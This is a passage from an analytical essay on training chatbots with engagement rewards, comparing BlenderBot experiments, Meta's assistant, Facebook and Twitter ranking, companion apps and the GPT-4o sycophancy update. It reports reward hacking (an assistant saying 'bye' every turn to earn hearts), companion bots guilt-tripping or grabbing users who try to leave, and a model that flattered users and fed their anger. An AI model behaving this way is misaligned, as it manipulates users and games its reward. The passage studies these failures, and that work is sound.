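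The greater risk is probably clear messages that are wrong. The user who couldn't have dairy understood the recipe and wrote 40 words because it was useless to them. If a developer rewarded reply length in a general assistant, the classifier could learn that answers that ignore part of a request tend to draw long corrections. BlenderBot was a social chatbot, so this experiment provides little evidence about that risk.

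### Rewarding happy replies instead

Pang and colleagues also tried rewards that reflected how the user seemed to feel. Besides "joy and length", they trained one classifier to predict replies with positive sentiment and another for positive or neutral sentiment. All three required replies of at least five words, partly because the emotion-recognition tools worked poorly on very short messages.

Each of these rewards reduced unfriendly messages from 9.0% to 6.0%. Controversial messages fell to 13.0% when neutral replies counted as good, 9.5% when only positive ones did, and 8.5% with the joy reward. The joy reward led by 9.5 points with crowdworkers, close to the 20-word reward's 12-point lead, so it seems to have kept most of the benefit while making the bot less confrontational.

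These rewards also have problems. "Perfect, thanks!" has two words, so it would count as a failure under all three. The joy reward would also penalise a kind response to someone whose father has just died, because their next message is unlikely to be joyful however well the chatbot responds. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that reducing controversy could discourage serious conversations, such as those about injustice or an upsetting experience. Insincere messages were also slightly more common, at 22.5% versus 20.0%, though this difference is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

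Han and colleagues tested a related reward on real users of Meta's assistant. They rewarded messages that seemed likely to get a heart, then randomly assigned people to a version with no such reward, a moderate one or a strong one. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate reward and 28% with the strong one, but helpfulness scores from a separate model fell by about 4% and 16%.

The strong reward also made the assistant say goodbye too often. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the assistant said it at every turn while the user typed gibberish. The researchers attribute this to people often ending conversations with a heart. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

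This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the developers wanted. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their messages with about half as many follow-up questions as the version without the reward. Rewarding longer replies had roughly the opposite effect on BlenderBot, which asked for information more often, but neither the extra questions nor the goodbyes necessarily helped users.

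### What newer systems have and haven't tested

No published study appears to have repeated the reply-length experiment with a current language model or extended it with reinforcement learning, which Pang and colleagues left for future work. Jaques and colleagues had earlier used reinforcement learning to reward word counts, but with chatbots that people rated poorly. Jason Weston, one of the BlenderBot researchers, later worked with Jin and colleagues on the method that sorts users' messages by function, regardless of length.

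The closest successor is a Meta system for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers trained to predict several user reactions, including thumbs up, hearts and written feedback. One classifier predicted whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, much like the "replied" signal. None predicted the number of words in the reply.

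In a small study, the classifiers that predicted whether a user would continue or give a thumbs up mostly agreed with a model trained on annotators' preferences about which versions of the chatbot were better. Nie and colleagues still decided against using models of user behaviour as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, because such models were too easy to hack. They used the two classifiers only as extra scores when ranking candidate responses for the training data.

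Part of the problem was that the classifiers relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little on the quality of the latest message. The proportion of positive reactions also varied by activity, such as romantic role-play or image generation, so a classifier could do well by recognising the activity. A classifier trained on reply length could easily have the same weaknesses, since some people and subjects produce long replies whatever the chatbot says.

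One version of Meta's chatbot engaged users less after developers pushed a reward too far. A reward model preferred its messages to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, a higher win rate than successful versions had. But in a test with real users, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The main reward came from annotators who compared responses, so even a reward based on direct judgements can mislead. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

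Reinforcement learning could also produce larger changes than sample-and-rerank. If a chatbot insults people in one of every 1,000 messages it generates, choosing from 20 independent candidates can raise that rate to at most about 2%. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because it changes how likely the model is to generate an insult. Current assistants probably insult people much less often than BlenderBot did, but training could still make a rare behaviour common if that behaviour reliably drew long replies.

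A new experiment would need to be much larger than the original. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unfriendly messages from 9.0% to 12.5%, researchers would need about 1,200 messages from each version, assuming independent samples. They would also need to send those messages to real users to check whether replies got longer and whether the extra words were stories, answers or complaints.

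## What engagement rewards did in social feeds and companion apps

In January 2018, Facebook started giving comments more weight when ranking posts from people and publishers in its News Feed. It used a comment-length threshold much like the five-word one in the BlenderBot experiment, and the reward was a higher place in the feed.

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions". Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts that inspire discussion in the comments, especially between friends and family. He also promised to keep demoting "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

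Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that, in an internal note from December 2017, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a "significant" comment 30. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). "Thank you, this looks wonderful" and "You should be ashamed of yourself" would both qualify.

Suppose a photo of bread pudding gets 300 likes, while a post saying "Bread pudding is for people who can't bake" gets 10 likes and 20 indignant comments, each with at least five different words. At one point per like and 30 per comment of that length, the photo earns 300 points and the insult earns 610. Facebook also adjusted the total for how close people were, multiplying it by 0.3 for strangers. If only strangers responded to the insult, it would earn 183 points, so an argument between strangers earned less than the same argument between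 friends.

To set the weights, Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments that gave some people extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts they would write. Facebook therefore gave comments a high weight partly because they keep people posting. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out that the note didn't mention asking people about the content of the comments.

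### What the company found about angry posts

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report from internal documents that the change slowed a steep decline in comments and had a mostly positive effect on the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by data scientists in the summer of 2018, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had fallen.

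That autumn, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were doing best. One list, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed struggled to get attention for articles about animals and self-care. It had a commercial interest in the ranking, but Facebook's own research supported part of the complaint. In a memo that November, a researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and then found the same pattern at other popular publishers.

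Publishers and politicians could also change what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

At first, the feed could only choose among posts people had already written, as in sample-and-rerank. Publishers then learned which posts the feed rewarded and wrote more like them, which changed the posts available, as reinforcement learning changes a chatbot's messages. However, the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and the team had a reason to blame Facebook.

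Facebook had more direct evidence about angry emoji than about angry comments. According to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. In September 2020, the company stopped giving those reactions any weight. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

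It also stopped counting single-character comments. Until then, a comment of just "." was worth 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed.

### How much of this was due to comments

Facebook disputed that its ranking had caused wider social division. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then a Facebook vice president, accused the newspaper of quoting selectively and denied that the company systematically ignored inconvenient research. He didn't discuss the points the ranking gave to comments.

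The 2018 formula also rewarded sharing, which is a stronger reason to doubt that comments were to blame. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts, and several of their proposed fixes targeted long chains of sharing. The documents don't separate the effect of rewarding comments from that of rewarding shares.

Facebook later changed its ranking of political posts to put less weight on how likely someone was to comment on or share them. *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), a company page updated in later years, reports that in surveys, people who had this version said they saw less content that they didn't find valuable. Facebook adopted the change worldwide in July 2022. The page gives no figures for the surveys, but the result suggests that predicted comments and shares had been a poor guide to what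 people valued in political posts.

Evidence about lasting effects on users' politics is mixed. Using survey data from Italy and the United States, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) concluded in *Ranking for engagement* that the 2018 change contributed to ideological extremism and hostility between political camps. In an experiment described in CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, some users got a chronological feed for three months. They saw less uncivil content but more political and untrustworthy content, and their political attitudes didn't change.

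A public post also has an audience. Someone who comments on an offensive post may want to warn other readers, defend a friend or win an argument in public. Others can then answer that comment, so one provocation can produce thousands of replies. If an assistant insults someone in a private conversation, only that person can reply, and there is nobody else to persuade. A chatbot should therefore gain less from provocation than a publisher does, even if both get credit for every long reply.

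### Angry posts that people didn't want

In early 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets using predictions of several kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply, but not how long the reply would be. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that the extra exposure a tweet got was particularly sensitive to its rates of likes and replies.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users that February. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet.

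The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one:

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger they felt while reading | +0.27 |
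| Happiness they felt while reading | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see tweets like these, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like these, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The engagement feed was angrier and more hostile than the chronological feed. People liked its tweets very slightly more overall, but liked its political tweets less. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have missed this, much as averaging across social chat and task work can hide opposite patterns in the two.

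Because each participant judged both feeds, the results can't be due to one feed having angrier or more generous users. The comparison also accounts for whom people chose to follow. However, participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and judging 20 tweets in a questionnaire differs from scrolling past them. We also can't tell from the study how much of the anger came from rewarding replies, because the ranking used other signals too.

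Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences, picking the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from their set of roughly 20. This feed was less angry and hostile than the engagement feed, but the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own political side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds, so asking people what they want doesn't remove all divisive content.

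A later study of X, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found that Democrats tended to reply to posts that clashed with their values in order to confront them. The researchers think the ranking learned from those replies and showed these users more such posts, but they say this explanation still needs a causal test.

If they are right, the feed treated a complaint as a request for more, which is the same mistake as counting the 40-word dairy complaint as praise for the recipe. The mistake may last longer in a feed because X always has more posts to object to, whereas a user correcting a recipe usually stops once it is right.

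### What people wrote after saying goodbye

Companion apps are closer to the BlenderBot case because the conversations are private and a chatbot writes the messages. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* examined what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave. The researchers ran 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, they had GPT-4o hold four exchanges with the chatbot and then sent a goodbye. They counted a response as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss or ignored the goodbye.

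| App | Manipulative responses to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% without Flourish, a wellbeing app that the researchers included as a contrast. The study doesn't show why the chatbots responded this way. Training for engagement could produce such messages, but so could a developer's instructions or a character written to be possessive. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps other than Flourish, even though its developers used rewards for longer conversations in the tests described earlier.

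To test whether the messages worked, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then send a ready-made goodbye. The chatbot replied with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

The last column below divides the average number of words by the average number of messages:

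| Chatbot's response to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Words written afterwards | Words per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 2.48 | 11 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 17.39 | 5 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 1.59 | 16.06 | 10 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 13.83 | 9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 10.52 | 11 |
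| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 9.89 | 11 |

Every manipulative message got people to write more in total, between four and seven times as much as after the neutral farewell. The increase came from people sending more replies, and none of the manipulative messages made the average reply longer. After the promise of one more thing, replies were less than half as long as after a neutral farewell, since people wrote things like "Sure what is it?"

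A reward for total words or further turns would therefore favour all five tactics, while a reward for replies of at least 20 words might favour none. The "replied" signal from the BlenderBot experiment would probably favour them most clearly, because most people who got a neutral farewell seem to have left without replying.

### Anger, curiosity and politeness

The researchers asked participants how they had felt just after the chatbot's response, then tested which feelings explained the extra writing. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time. This fits the idea that some people stayed just long enough to object. Curiosity helped explain the effect of promising one more thing. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increases.

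The experiment randomly assigned the chatbot's response but not people's feelings, so this analysis can't prove that anger or curiosity caused people to write. Participants also rated their feelings after chatting, so what they had just done may have influenced their ratings. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the conclusion about enjoyment. The promise of one more thing raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at around 57. The promise worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. But the researchers could attribute only about 0.3 extra messages per person to curiosity, whereas the same promise had drawn more than three extra messages in the first experiment.

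The replies show another reason people kept writing. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had continued after a manipulative message, and sorted the replies into overlapping categories. About 75% of these people said again that they wanted to leave, 43% replied politely, 31% showed curiosity and 15% reacted negatively. One participant reassured the needy chatbot that it had "been more than enough". Another offered to come back after eight that evening, after the chatbot had supposedly grabbed their arm.

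Some people therefore soften a refusal for a machine, as Bea did when she turned down Rose's coffee. This matters for the argument that users have no relationship with a chatbot to protect, because the chatbot in this experiment acted as if they had one, and many people went along with it. Users might not be as polite to a plain assistant that had given them a bad recipe.

In three sets of chatbot conversations that the researchers checked, only 12% to 23% of conversations contained a goodbye. If the companion apps had similar rates, a manipulative response to a goodbye would occur in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. Saying goodbye also carries social obligations that asking about a recipe doesn't, and a person who has tried to leave has shown much more clearly what they want than most users ever do. However, the study told participants to say goodbye, so some may have been happy to continue.

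The tactics differ in whether they put people off later. In another experiment, 1,137 people imagined receiving one of the messages and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 for a neutral response, 74 for the message in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm, and 43 for the promise of one more thing, which was not significantly different from neutral. If real users behave the same way, a developer who checked whether people came back could identify the coercive messages as a problem but miss the one that drew the most writing.

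### When the reward was approval

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It didn't estimate how much each one contributed, so we can't tell how much of the problem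 came from the ratings.

Rewarding approval causes different failures from rewarding replies. Suppose a user plans to spend their savings on a bread pudding restaurant. An assistant that calls the plan brilliant may get a thumbs up and a two-word reply, while one that points out the flaws may get a thumbs down and a long defence of the plan. Rewarding approval would then favour the flattery. Rewarding reply length would favour the criticism, but it would also favour an insult that provoked a long reply.

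A reward for approval and a reward for longer user replies can favor the same behavior. A flattered user might write several more paragraphs about the restaurant, and someone whose anger the assistant encourages may also write much more. Adding the word count of user replies to a reward for approval therefore wouldn't reliably prevent sycophancy.

The sycophantic model also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave it to a small share of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company has since committed to blocking a release over such concerns even when the A/B test looks good.
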